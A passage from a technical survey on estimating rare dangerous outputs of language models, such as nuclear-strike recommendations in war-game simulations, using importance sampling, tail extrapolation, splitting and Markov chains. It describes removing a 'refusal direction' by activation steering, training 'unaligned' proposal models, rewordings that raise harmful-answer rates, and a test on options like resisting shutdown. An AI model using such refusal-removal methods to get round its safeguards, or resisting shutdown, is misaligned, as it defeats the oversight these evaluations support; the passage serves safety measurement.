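| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The last column gives the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so it is probably somewhat too high. The researchers checked for this by plain sampling on 100 of the requests, with 100 responses to each version. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, so noise in the estimates doesn't fully explain the difference. The experiment shows that the rate varies very widely between wordings. It doesn't show that rewording a request makes it more dangerous on average, because it compares one original with the worst of 25 alternatives.

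When estimates vary this much, a few wordings can determine the average. If the 25 rewordings in the first row were equally likely, the worst one alone would put Phi-4's average at about 0.0076 or more, roughly 8,000 times the estimate for the original. An evaluator who tests each crisis in a single wording could be wrong by a similar factor, although nobody has repeated the experiment with nuclear scenarios. The remedy is to treat wording as another blank in the template, with its own probabilities. Angell and colleagues suggest a two-level estimate that combines their estimates for single queries with methods like Wu and Hilton's for distributions of queries.

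They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts. If a share F of prompts have a rate at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ

They calculated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and found that the formula predicted the other 70% well. Applying a threshold to noisy estimates biases F, as in the example with 1,000 scenarios. Because they split the rewordings at random, most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, so this was more a test of new wordings than of new requests. F also contains no information about rates higher than any in the test set.

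### Forecasting the worst of many scenarios

Jones and colleagues try to predict those higher rates by extrapolation. Let Q(n) be the rate that only one scenario in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest rate to expect among n scenarios. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises linearly with ln n. Equivalently, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. They fit the line to the ten highest rates in the test set and extend it to larger n.

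For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 scenarios the top 1% have rates above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have rates above 10⁻⁵. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Multiplying by 5/6 twice more gives 8.0, so the forecast rate for the worst of 100,000 scenarios is about 0.0003. The forecast is sensitive to the highest observations. If the top 0.1% had rates above 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast would be about 0.0013, almost four times as high.

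To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling enough answers to every request would have taken a great deal of compute, so in most experiments they used the likelihood of one fixed harmful sentence as each request's rate, which takes a single forward pass. This likelihood is only a stand-in, since it may not grow with n in the same way as the total probability of harmful answers.

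The extrapolation used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest likelihood among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. With test sets of 1,000 requests, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p over all the test requests, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers a false sense of security. The extrapolation was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

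Two further tests are closer to what an evaluator of nuclear recommendations would want. In one, instead of using a fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But both the forecasts and the values they were checked against came from the highest of many noisy counts, so they may share an upward bias.

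The other test used two-option questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set the assistant's role. The researchers read the probability of the misaligned option directly. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set made the misaligned option the more likely one. A nuclear menu without a rationale has the same format, so this method would be natural to try there.

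The researchers assume that the test scenarios and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. The method also works only if the highest rates in the test set help predict the rates beyond them. In the earlier example with 0.1% dangerous scenarios, a test of 1,000 scenarios drawn from D has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous ones. All ten of the highest rates would then be 0.000001, and the method would forecast the same rate for a million scenarios, even though about 1,000 of those would have a rate of 0.01.

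## Importance sampling over free-text responses

When a model gives its advice in prose, an evaluator can't read the probability of a recommendation from an answer letter. If the crisis is also fixed, the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The evaluator can still use importance sampling by drawing responses from an altered version of the target model that recommends nuclear use more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

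### The weight of a whole response

Let P be the target model and Q the altered one. Both write one token at a time, so the importance weight of a response is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w(y) = [P(y₁ | x) / Q(y₁ | x)] × … × [P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁) / Q(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)]

Sampling a response from Q gives the denominators, and running the target model once over the finished text gives the numerators. The weight has one factor for each generated token and none for the prompt, however long, because both models take the prompt as given. Small disagreements between the models compound across these factors. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10% on a token's probability. Over 300 tokens, the average squared weight is then about e³, or 20, compared with 1 for identical models.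 If they typically differ by 30%, it is about e²⁷, or 5 × 10¹¹. A good proposal therefore has to change the model enough to produce the event, but otherwise as little as possible.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts that correspond to these two demands. Let r be the probability of the event under Q. Then

Var(p̂) = (p² / N) × [(1 − r) / r + χ² / r]

The first term, event scarcity, is large when the proposal rarely produces the event. The second measures how uneven the weights are among event responses. It depends on

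χ² = Σ P(y | event)² / Q(y | event) − 1

with the sum over all event responses. This is zero if the proposal makes every event response more probable by the same factor, and it grows when the proposal favours some at the expense of others.

The formula follows from the definition of the weight, which for an event response is (p / r) × P(y | event) / Q(y | event). The average of w²A over samples from Q is therefore r × (p / r)² × (1 + χ²), which equals p²(1 + χ²) / r. Subtracting p², the square of the mean, and dividing by N gives the variance of the estimate.

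Plain sampling is the case where r = p and χ² = 0. A proposal that produces the event in half of its samples, with even weights, needs 100 samples for a relative error of 10%. If χ² is 10 instead, it needs 2,100. A proposal that produces the event in only 5% of its samples, but with even weights, needs 1,900. Making the event ten times as common can therefore slightly increase the number of samples needed if the weights become uneven.

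### A proposal that misses one path

Suppose a model can recommend a nuclear strike in two ways. It can open with the recommendation, or it can work through the alternatives and recommend a strike at the end. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all responses of the same kind have the same weight.

| | Opens with the strike | Ends with the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target model | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |
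| Probability under the proposal | 0.5 | 0.0000001 |
| Importance weight | 0.000018 | 10 |

The true rate is 0.00001. In a batch of 1,000 samples, about 500 open with the strike, and they contribute 500 × 0.000018 / 1,000 = 0.000009. Only one batch in 10,000 contains a response from the second path. That response adds 10 / 1,000, so the batch reports about 0.01, a thousand times the true rate. The average over all batches is

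0.000009 + 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The estimator is unbiased, but only because a rare and absurdly high estimate makes up for thousands that are slightly too low.

The standard error calculated from a typical batch is about 3% of the estimate. But by the variance formula, χ² is about 50,000 and the true relative error is about 1,000%, the same as for 1,000 runs of plain sampling. Plain sampling would nearly always return zero, so the evaluator would know to do more runs, whereas the proposal returns a believable number with a small error bar.

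In this example the typical estimate is only 10% too low. If the target model's two probabilities were swapped, nearly every batch would give an estimate of 0.000001, a tenth of the true rate, with the same reassuring 3%. Arief and colleagues' searches had the same problem when they found only one of two failure regions. The evaluator could plot those regions, which is impossible for the space of possible responses, and a model may have many more than two ways of arguing for a strike.

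### Why effective sample size can't certify coverage

Evaluators often check their weights by computing an effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size of the weights equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal, and it falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to dominate. The formula used earlier for answers from the same base scenario has the same name but measures something else.

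In a typical batch from the two-path example, the 500 event responses all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 500, the maximum. It would still be 500 if the missing path held 90% of the probability. With infinitely many samples, the ratio of effective to actual event samples would be 1 / (1 + χ²), or about one in 50,000. The typical batch doesn't reveal this because it contains no response from the missing path, whose weight would lower the effective sample size.

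Trained samplers fail in the same way. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes a test distribution with eight well-separated clusters. A sampler that matched one cluster exactly had an effective sample size of 98% to nearly 100% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Neural networks trained on the same kind of problem covered two clusters and had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the maximum, while missing 78% to 87% of the probability. Checking effective sample size catches samplers that waste draws where the target distribution has little probability, but it misses those that fit only part of the target well, which are more dangerous here.

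There are reasons besides coverage to doubt the formula. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, retraced its derivation and concluded that it depends on too many assumptions to be a reasonable approximation of what it is supposed to measure. The estimated variance is also an unreliable test, because a small value is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a rule of stopping once the estimated variance is small will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, even if the problem needs vastly more samples.

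One check uses an event response from outside the batch, for example one sampled from a different proposal or written by a person. The evaluator can compute its weight with a single pass through each model and compare it with the weights in the batch. In the example, a response that ends with a strike would have a weight of 10, over 500,000 times those weights. Real responses vary much more, so the evaluator should compare several. The check works only for paths that someone has thought to look for.

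### Steering the target model

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. For harmful requests, they use a known method for finding a "refusal direction". They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, average the activations for each set, and take the difference. During sampling, they remove part of this direction from the activations h:

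h_new = h − λ (r · h) r

Here r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the direction is fully removed and the model refuses much less often. λ was often set below 1, because full removal moves the model too far from the target.

Two further settings bring the proposal closer to the target model. One mixes the two models' next-token probabilities, with a share α from the target:

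Q_mix = (1 − α) Q + α P

The other approach switches back to the target model after a set number of tokens. From that point on, every ratio in the weight is 1. If the steered model writes only the first 20 tokens of a 300-token response, the weight is a product of 20 ratios instead of 300. This works well for refusals, since the first few words often determine whether a model will comply. It would probably work less well for a model that first surveys the options and decides on a strike in its third paragraph.

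Mixing guarantees the support condition but protects only weakly against large weights. It limits each token's ratio to 1/α, so with α = 0.1 the limit for a 200-token response is 10²⁰⁰. An evaluator could instead choose once, at the start, whether the steered model or the target model writes the whole response. That would limit the weight of any response to 10, and the variance to about ten times that of plain sampling. However, this method would do little to help find a missing path. In the two-path example, the second path's probability would rise only from 0.0000001 to 0.00000019, so about one batch in 5,300 would include it.

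To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, the researchers used a version of the cross-entropy method. They sampled responses from many random combinations of settings, and then picked the combination φ with the lowest value of

−(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) A(yᵢ) log Q_φ(yᵢ)

This method favours settings that make the responses found so far that contain the rare action probable, and counts each response in proportion to its importance weight. Scoring a new combination of settings takes one forward pass per stored response and no new sampling. The settings were chosen on 10% of the requests and then used for all the others.

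The main test used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and five chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters: two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. A small language model fine-tuned for the benchmark gave each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed well with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. A second test measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, as the judge. Overall, the researchers report that their method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for rates of around one in 10,000.

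The reference values limit what these comparisons can show. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 produces on average one harmful response in 10,000 plain samples, and has a 37% chance of producing none. The researchers excluded requests that produced none. Ten harmful responses place the rate only between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the estimates are accurate for rates of one in 1,000 and above, weak evidence near one in 10,000, and no evidence below that.

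Some of their estimates are far lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². With an estimate that small, Phi-4 would almost never write the harmful answers in the sample by itself. It may more readily write other harmful answers that the steered model didn't produce, which is another reason for caution about the lowest figures in the rewording experiment.

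For nuclear recommendations, the refusal direction may be the wrong one to remove, since a model that advises restraint isn't necessarily refusing anything. The procedure for sycophancy seems easier to adapt. The researchers gave the model system prompts that either encouraged the trait or asked it to be helpful, kept the coherent answers that did or didn't show the trait, and used the difference in activations between the two sets. An evaluator could do the same with prompts for a hawkish adviser and an ordinary one. Steering requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models a ministry might buy. Angell and colleagues explain how their importance weights would extend to reasoning models and to conversations of several turns, but they tested neither.

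### Training a proposal

Yang and colleagues object that steering needs examples of the event to find the direction and tune the settings, and that evaluators lack these examples when the event is very rare. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the target model to produce the event without using any examples of it.

The training signal is a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the average log-likelihood of that token over all positions in a response, which is informative even when the token never comes up. At each of 300 steps, the program samples 128 responses from the current proposal and adjusts a small set of added weights to increase

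S(y) − λ R(y)

where S is the surrogate and R measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the target model's. After training, the researchers freeze the proposal and draw fresh responses for the estimate, so the ordinary argument for unbiasedness applies.

R is a sum over positions of the KL divergence from the proposal's next-token distribution to the target's. The penalty uses KL even though χ² appears in the variance formula, because the largest contributions to χ² come from responses to which the proposal gives too little probability. A batch usually leaves these responses out, which makes the estimate of χ² too low. The KL penalty is largest where the proposal gives too much probability, and those responses do appear in the batch. The program raises λ when the effective sample size is below a target and lowers λ when it is above. The researchers use the effective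 sample size only as rough feedback and say explicitly that it can't guarantee coverage.

A surrogate can safely be too broad but not too narrow. If it also favours responses that aren't events, the judge rejects them and the evaluator wastes some samples. If it misses one way the event can happen, the proposal may almost never sample it, which is the two-path problem again. For example, a surrogate based on the phrase "nuclear strike" would miss a response that advises the president to "authorise the tactical option". In a preliminary experiment with a proposal trained on the single token "connect", errors grew both when the event also allowed other tokens and when it required additional ones.

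#### Scoring by quantile log error

To compare estimators, Yang and colleagues needed a measure that rare, extreme estimates wouldn't dominate. The usual choice is the average squared relative error, (p̂/p − 1)². An estimate of zero has a squared error of only 1, while estimates 10 and 100 times too high have squared errors of 81 and 9,801. An estimator that is nearly always far too low can therefore look excellent until one huge estimate appears, which may take more repetitions than is practical to run. This happened in their data. The estimates for one very rare token were scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure they showed the largest improvement over plain sampling.

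They use the quantile log error instead. For each repetition, they compute |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, the number of factors of ten between the estimate p̂ and the true rate p, and take the 95th percentile over repetitions. A score of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero has infinite error.

In the two-path example, this score is about 0.05 to 0.1, because a typical estimate is only slightly too low and the one batch in 10,000 doesn't affect the 95th percentile. If the target model's probabilities are reversed, the score is about 1. The score therefore describes what an evaluator should expect from one run of the procedure. It doesn't test for bias, and it excludes the worst 5% of estimates, however bad they are. Calculating it also requires the true rate, so it can be used to rank methods on a benchmark, but an evaluator can't use it to judge how good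 a new estimate is.

#### Results on one token and on three

The experiments covered 319 events with rates down to about one in a billion. Of these, 246 were single tokens, 63 were profanity thresholds and 10 were combinations of three tokens. GPT-2 Small generated responses of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 generated responses of 10 tokens. The reference values for single tokens came from the next-token probabilities of ordinary responses, as described earlier.

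For single tokens with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples for a typical event to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the comparison is about 37 minutes on one graphics processor against 25 days. In this range of rates, importance sampling reduced compute by an average factor of more than 800 at every response length and accuracy shown, the strictest accuracy being within a factor of about three. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small at the same length.

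The next table shows the events that required three tokens in a 10-token response from GPT-2 Small. The gain is the compute for plain sampling divided by the compute for the trained proposal, so a gain below 1 means the trained proposal used more compute.

| Tokens | Rate, in this order | Gain | Rate, in any order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.007 |
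| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |

In six of the ten cases, plain sampling would have taken less compute than importance sampling. The published figures imply that training a proposal took about as much compute as 67,000 plain runs, whatever the event. For an event with rate p, plain sampling needs about 3/p runs for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten, because with fewer runs, more than 5% of estimates would be zero. Training a proposal therefore saves compute only when the rate is below about one in 22,000.

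The 800-fold gain is therefore larger than the 11-fold one mostly because the events were rarer. The number of samples needed after training is better evidence that combinations are harder. Single tokens with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ needed about 350 samples at this length. The rarest combination needed 1,152 when the order was fixed and 4,096 when it wasn't, even though both versions were far more common than the single tokens. The proposal has more paths to cover when the tokens can come in any order.

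The profanity events are the closest to events scored by a judge that reads the whole response. At the strictest threshold, where the rate for GPT-2 Small is about 0.00009, the trained proposal needed 64 samples, compared with about 35,000 for plain sampling, but training it would probably take as much compute as it saved. A surrogate for profanity is easy to write because the classifier adds up a fixed score for each word. Finding a surrogate for "recommends nuclear use" is much harder. A recommendation with its reasons would also take several hundred tokens, while the longest responses in these experiments had 50.

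### Markov chains on a tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use neither a steered model nor a trained one. They give each response a score f(y) that rises towards the event, and they sample from a tilted version of the target distribution:

P_λ(y) = P(y) × exp(λ f(y)) / Z(λ)

Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No program can sample from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a modified copy of the one before. At each step, the program cuts the current response at a random point, lets the target model write a new ending, and accepts the result with probability

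min(1, exp(λ [f(new) − f(old)]))

The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule when responses have a fixed length, as they did here. The evaluator therefore needs no token likelihoods, as long as they can have the model continue a partial response. This is one of the few approaches that could work on a closed model.

The researchers tested it on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. In one test, they estimated how often its 100-token continuations would score as very hard to read on a standard readability formula. They ran chains at ten strengths of tilt in each direction and combined them with 200,000 plain samples. For the same number of generated tokens, this could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. The extreme cases included a story about a character called "Trurururu" whose name took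 over the text. The model gave such text a high probability even though its training data contained nothing like it.

These estimates are consistent but biased, for two reasons. First, each chain starts from an ordinary response and approaches the tilted distribution only gradually. Dorman and colleagues discard the first 10% of each chain and drop any tilt for which parallel chains disagree too much, but a chain of any finite length still depends somewhat on its starting point. Second, Z(λ) is unknown and has to be estimated from the same samples, so the estimate is a ratio of two noisy sums, as in Wu and Hilton's random walk through inputs.

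With one sample from a single tilt, that ratio is 1 if the response is the event and 0 if it isn't, so its average is the event's rate under the tilted distribution rather than under the target model. This bias shrinks as the chain grows, but averaging more short chains reduces only the variance. As a check, the researchers compared their results with those from chains half as long. In the far tails, some estimates changed by almost their entire value, so the researchers consider only the order of magnitude of those estimates reliable.

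The method also needs a graded score. If f is 1 for a nuclear recommendation and 0 for everything else, a chain that hasn't yet reached a nuclear recommendation accepts every change, which amounts to plain sampling with correlated runs. Dorman and colleagues suggest a proxy, such as the number of words that often appear in unsafe text.

Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their single-token events, using their own surrogate as the score and somewhat more compute than their own method used. Both methods came close to the true rate for an event with a rate of 0.0006, and both gave about 0.000007 for a true rate of 0.000011. For the three rarer tokens, the chains never produced the event, so the estimate was zero, even when the chains passed the standard convergence check. The comparison may understate how well the chains can perform, because the tilts were the same for every event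 and raised the rate of even the most common token only from 0.06% to 0.10%. Stronger tilts might have done better.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the event occurs

All of these methods estimate how often the judge says yes. Suppose the true rate of nuclear recommendations is 0.00001, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. It might, for instance, flag a response that describes a strike in detail before advising against it. The rate it reports is

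0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00101

This estimate is about 100 times too high. Drawing more samples makes it more precise but does not correct the error.

Subtracting the judge's error rate is rarely practical. To estimate a rate of 0.00001 to within 10%, the evaluator would have to know the judge's false-positive rate to within 0.000001, which would take about a billion responses known to be harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but give no error rate for theirs.

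With importance sampling, the same errors can also be hard to notice. Suppose that half of the responses from an ideal proposal are real events, each with weight 0.00002, and the other half are ordinary responses, each with weight 2. In a batch of 1,000, the judge will wrongly flag an average of 0.5 ordinary responses. About 61% of batches will contain no such error and give the true rate of 0.00001. The others will give estimates of about 0.002 or more. The false positives act like the neglected path in the earlier example, except that here the estimates that look like outliers are the ones that reflect the judge's definition of the event. The false positives would also mislead a search for a better proposal, because the cross-entropy method counts event responses by weight, and nearly all the weight would belong to harmless responses that the judge had wrongly flagged.

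To correct for false alarms, people can read the flagged responses and count only those they confirm. With plain sampling, ten million runs would give them about 10,000 false alarms to read along with 100 real recommendations. The ideal proposal reaches the same precision with 100 samples. The judge would flag about 50 of these, nearly all correctly, and people could read them all in an afternoon. This review doesn't recover recommendations that the judge missed, but those distort the estimate less as long as they are a small share of the total. A judge that misses one real recommendation in ten makes the estimate 10% too low, whether the event is common or rare.

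## Multi-step decisions and the conditions for an unbiased estimate

In a crisis simulation, a nuclear strike may come after a dozen turns in which the target model, its opponents and the simulator have all reacted to one another. Importance sampling still works on such a run. Every part of the simulation that the evaluator leaves unaltered cancels out, which simplifies the weight. However, the weight gets noisier with each turn the evaluator alters.

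### The weight of a whole simulation

In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, each turn begins with eight models, one per nation, writing private reasoning and then a list of actions. Another model summarises the consequences, which go into the next turn's prompts. Suppose we want the probability that one particular nation uses nuclear weapons. Let hₜ be that nation's prompt on turn t, and let yₜ be its model's full response, including the reasoning. Let eₜ be everything else that happens on the turn, meaning the other nations' responses and the simulator's output. The probability of a run is then

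P(run) = P(h₁) × Π P(yₜ | hₜ) E(eₜ | history)

with the product over all turns. If the evaluator replaces that nation's model with a proposal Q and changes nothing else, it becomes

Q(run) = P(h₁) × Π Q(yₜ | hₜ) E(eₜ | history)

The importance weight is the ratio of the two, in which P(h₁) and all the E terms cancel:

w(run) = Π P(yₜ | hₜ) / Q(yₜ | hₜ)

The other nations will behave differently in the altered runs because they face a more aggressive rival. Their terms still cancel, since a given response to a given history has the same probability in the original and altered runs. The evaluator therefore doesn't need likelihoods for the opponents, which could be closed models. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same cancellation for control systems whose surroundings can be sampled but have no known formula.

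The probabilities of random accidents in the simulator also cancel out of the weight, as long as the evaluator leaves them unchanged. The evaluator can make accidents more common, but the weight must then account for the change. For example, raising an accident's probability from 5% to 50% multiplies the weight by 0.1 when the accident happens and by 1.9 when it doesn't.

### Why the reasoning counts

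For models that reason first, Angell and colleagues propose the weight

w = P(r, a | x) / Q(r, a | x)

where r is the reasoning and a is the answer. The reasoning belongs in the weight even if the judge reads only the answer. Suppose a dangerous line of reasoning has probability 0.001 under the target model and 0.5 under the proposal, and both models then recommend a strike with probability 0.9. The answer's own ratio is 1, so an evaluator who used only that would report a rate of 0.45. The full weight is 0.002, which gives the correct rate of 0.0009.

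For conversations, they multiply the weights of the model's replies over all turns and draw the user's messages from a simulated user, whose probabilities cancel. They suggest both formulas for future work and report no experiments on either. They say limited compute restricted them to single replies from models that don't reason first.

When the answer is a menu letter, the evaluator can alter only the reasoning z and leave the answer to the target model. The estimate is then the average of

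[P(z | x) / Q(z | x)] × q(z)

where q(z) is the target model's probability of choosing the nuclear letter after that reasoning. In the earlier example, one rationale in 1,000 was dangerous and led to the nuclear letter with probability 0.02. Averaging q(z) over ordinary rationales needs about 91,000 of them for a relative error of 10%. An ideal proposal that wrote dangerous rationales half the time would need about 82.

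Real proposals will do worse because reasoning is long. A 10% difference per token gave an average squared weight of 20 over 300 tokens, but the same difference gives about 3 × 10⁴³ over 10,000 tokens.

### How the noise grows with the number of turns

Suppose each turn's ratio has an average square, or second moment, of 1.5, and the turns are independent. The average square of the product is the product of the average squares:

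1.5¹⁴ ≈ 292

A value of 1.5 per turn is already optimistic. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, the models could write up to 250 words of reasoning per turn, or roughly 330 tokens. To keep the value at 1.5 over 330 tokens, the proposal could typically differ from the target model by only about 3.5% per token.

A proposal that produces the event in half its runs, with equal weights, needs 100 runs for a relative error of 10%. If 14 turns of noise unrelated to the event also multiply those weights, the factor of 292 raises the number of runs to about 58,000. That is still far fewer than the ten million that plain sampling needs when the event's rate is 0.00001. At a rate of 0.001, plain sampling needs only 100,000, so the gain is small.

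Rivera and colleagues used the same model for all eight nations. Altering every copy of the model would make the weight depend on 112 responses instead of 14, and the average of its square would be about 5 × 10¹⁹.

### Altering less of the run

The simplest remedy is to alter only a few turns. Every unaltered turn has a ratio of 1, so with two altered turns the average square is 2.25, and the proposal in the example needs about 350 runs. The estimate stays unbiased even if the strike happens on an unaltered turn, because the target model can still choose it there. But such runs will be rare, so the evaluator needs some idea of when strikes happen. In Payne's games, the turns before a deadline would be natural ones to alter.

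An evaluator who doesn't know which turn matters can pick one at random in each run. The best weight for T turns is then

w(run) = T / Σ [Q(yₜ | hₜ) / P(yₜ | hₜ)]

which compares the target model with the mixture of all T proposals instead of with the one that happened to produce the run. Corso and colleagues use this kind of mixture weight, which provably has lower variance. It also prevents most extreme weights. If the altered turn happens to produce a response that the proposal would almost never write, the other 13 ratios usually keep the sum well away from zero. However, altering a single turn won't help much if the model uses nuclear weapons only after several escalating choices in a row.

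A second way to reduce noise is to stop multiplying ratios once the event has occurred. Given everything up to that point, the remaining ratios average exactly 1 under the proposal, so they add noise without changing the expected value. If the strike comes on turn 5, the average square of the weight is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, instead of 292. The evaluator can end the run there. Runs without a strike contribute zero, so their weights don't matter.

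### Proposals that depend on the state

A proposal that pushes equally hard on every turn adds noise on turns where pushing achieves nothing. It is better to push where a choice changes the chance of a later strike. If only the model's own choices are random, the ideal proposal, which Corso and colleagues derive, is

Q(action | state) = P(action | state) × V(after action) / V(state)

where V is the probability that the event eventually occurs. Suppose a run currently has a 0.001 chance of ending in a strike. The model threatens a city with probability 0.02, and after a threat the chance of a strike is 0.04. The ideal proposal makes the threat with probability 0.02 × 0.04 / 0.001 = 0.8. Every path to a strike then ends up with the same weight, 0.001, which is the true rate.

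Nobody knows V in advance, since its value at the start of the run is the quantity being estimated. Corso and colleagues learn an approximation by reinforcement learning and train several proposals at once, so that together they can cover different ways of failing. They tested this on a controller that keeps a pendulum upright and report more accurate estimates than several baselines. For a language model, a rough table of V for each rung of the escalation ladder might be enough to decide how strongly to steer on each turn. Errors in the table make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the weight corrects for whatever proposal the evaluator used.

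Corso and colleagues also point out that importance sampling is noisier when the altered actions have less influence on what happens next. If the opponent causes most of the escalation, altering only the target model's actions may not be enough.

### Splitting between turns

Splitting keeps the original model and avoids likelihood ratios. After each turn, the program copies the runs that seem closer to a nuclear strike, divides their weight among the copies, and drops some of the others. This suits a text simulation well because its state is mostly a transcript. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), the program saves everything the simulator needs to restart from a checkpoint. For a crisis game, that would include the military and economic variables and any private notes that later prompts contain. The copies also need fresh random numbers, or they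 will all continue the same way.

For example, suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 games, each with weight 0.001, and after seven turns ten of them have reached a limited nuclear strike. Their total weight is 0.01. The program makes a total of 500 copies from these ten, each with weight 0.00002, and keeps 500 of the 990 calmer games, each with weight 0.00198. If 25 of the copies and none of the calmer games end in full nuclear war, the estimated probability of full nuclear war is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005. Without splitting, the ten games would produce 0.5 full nuclear wars on average.

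The estimate is unbiased if the program randomly picks which games to copy within each group, in proportion to their weights, because each game's copies then have the same total weight on average as the game had before. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which splits half-finished responses instead of games, proves this for any way of grouping them, and notes that the general result holds even when the next step depends on the whole history, as it does in a game where every prompt includes past turns.

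The 500 copies share only ten histories, so they contain much less information than 500 independent games. A calm game that jumped straight to full nuclear war would add 0.00198, about four times the rest of the estimate. The choice of grouping also strongly affects efficiency. On one story prompt in that paper, with an event rate of about 0.000012, grouping by the event score alone was less efficient than plain sampling. Grouping by the model's internal activations early in the response and by the score later was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

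Splitting between turns requires only restarting the model from a saved transcript, so it could work on closed models. It can't help with a decision made within a single turn unless the evaluator can also pause and copy a half-finished response.

### Adding up the chance of first use

When the model chooses from a menu on each turn, the evaluator can use the probability of the nuclear option on every turn, whether or not the model takes it. Let qₜ be that probability, read after the reasoning on turn t. The earlier formula for a token's first appearance then works for turns too. For one run, the estimate is

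p̂ = Σ qₜ × [1 if there was no nuclear use before turn t, otherwise 0]

and the evaluator averages this over runs. It is unbiased because, given the run so far and the reasoning, qₜ is exactly the chance that the next choice is a nuclear one, and first use can happen on only one turn.

This works best when the risk is small and spread over many turns. If every turn of a 14-turn game has a one-in-10,000 chance of a strike, each run without a strike gives an estimate of 0.0014, and a few runs are enough. Counting strikes would take about 71,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10%.

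But unlike the average over rationales for a single answer, the estimate can be noisier than counting. Suppose one run in 1,000 enters a crisis in which the model has a 50% chance of striking on each turn until it does. Counting gives 1 for nearly every such run, while the sum of the per-turn probabilities is 0.5 if the model strikes on the first turn of the crisis and 2 if it strikes on the fourth. The variance is then about 1.5 times that of counting. For rare events it can't exceed about twice that of counting, so the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain.

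The evaluator can combine the sum with a proposal. Each qₜ still comes from the target model, but the evaluator multiplies it by the importance weight of everything sampled from the proposal before that choice, including the reasoning on turn t.

### What makes an estimate biased

Several common shortcuts break the proofs above:

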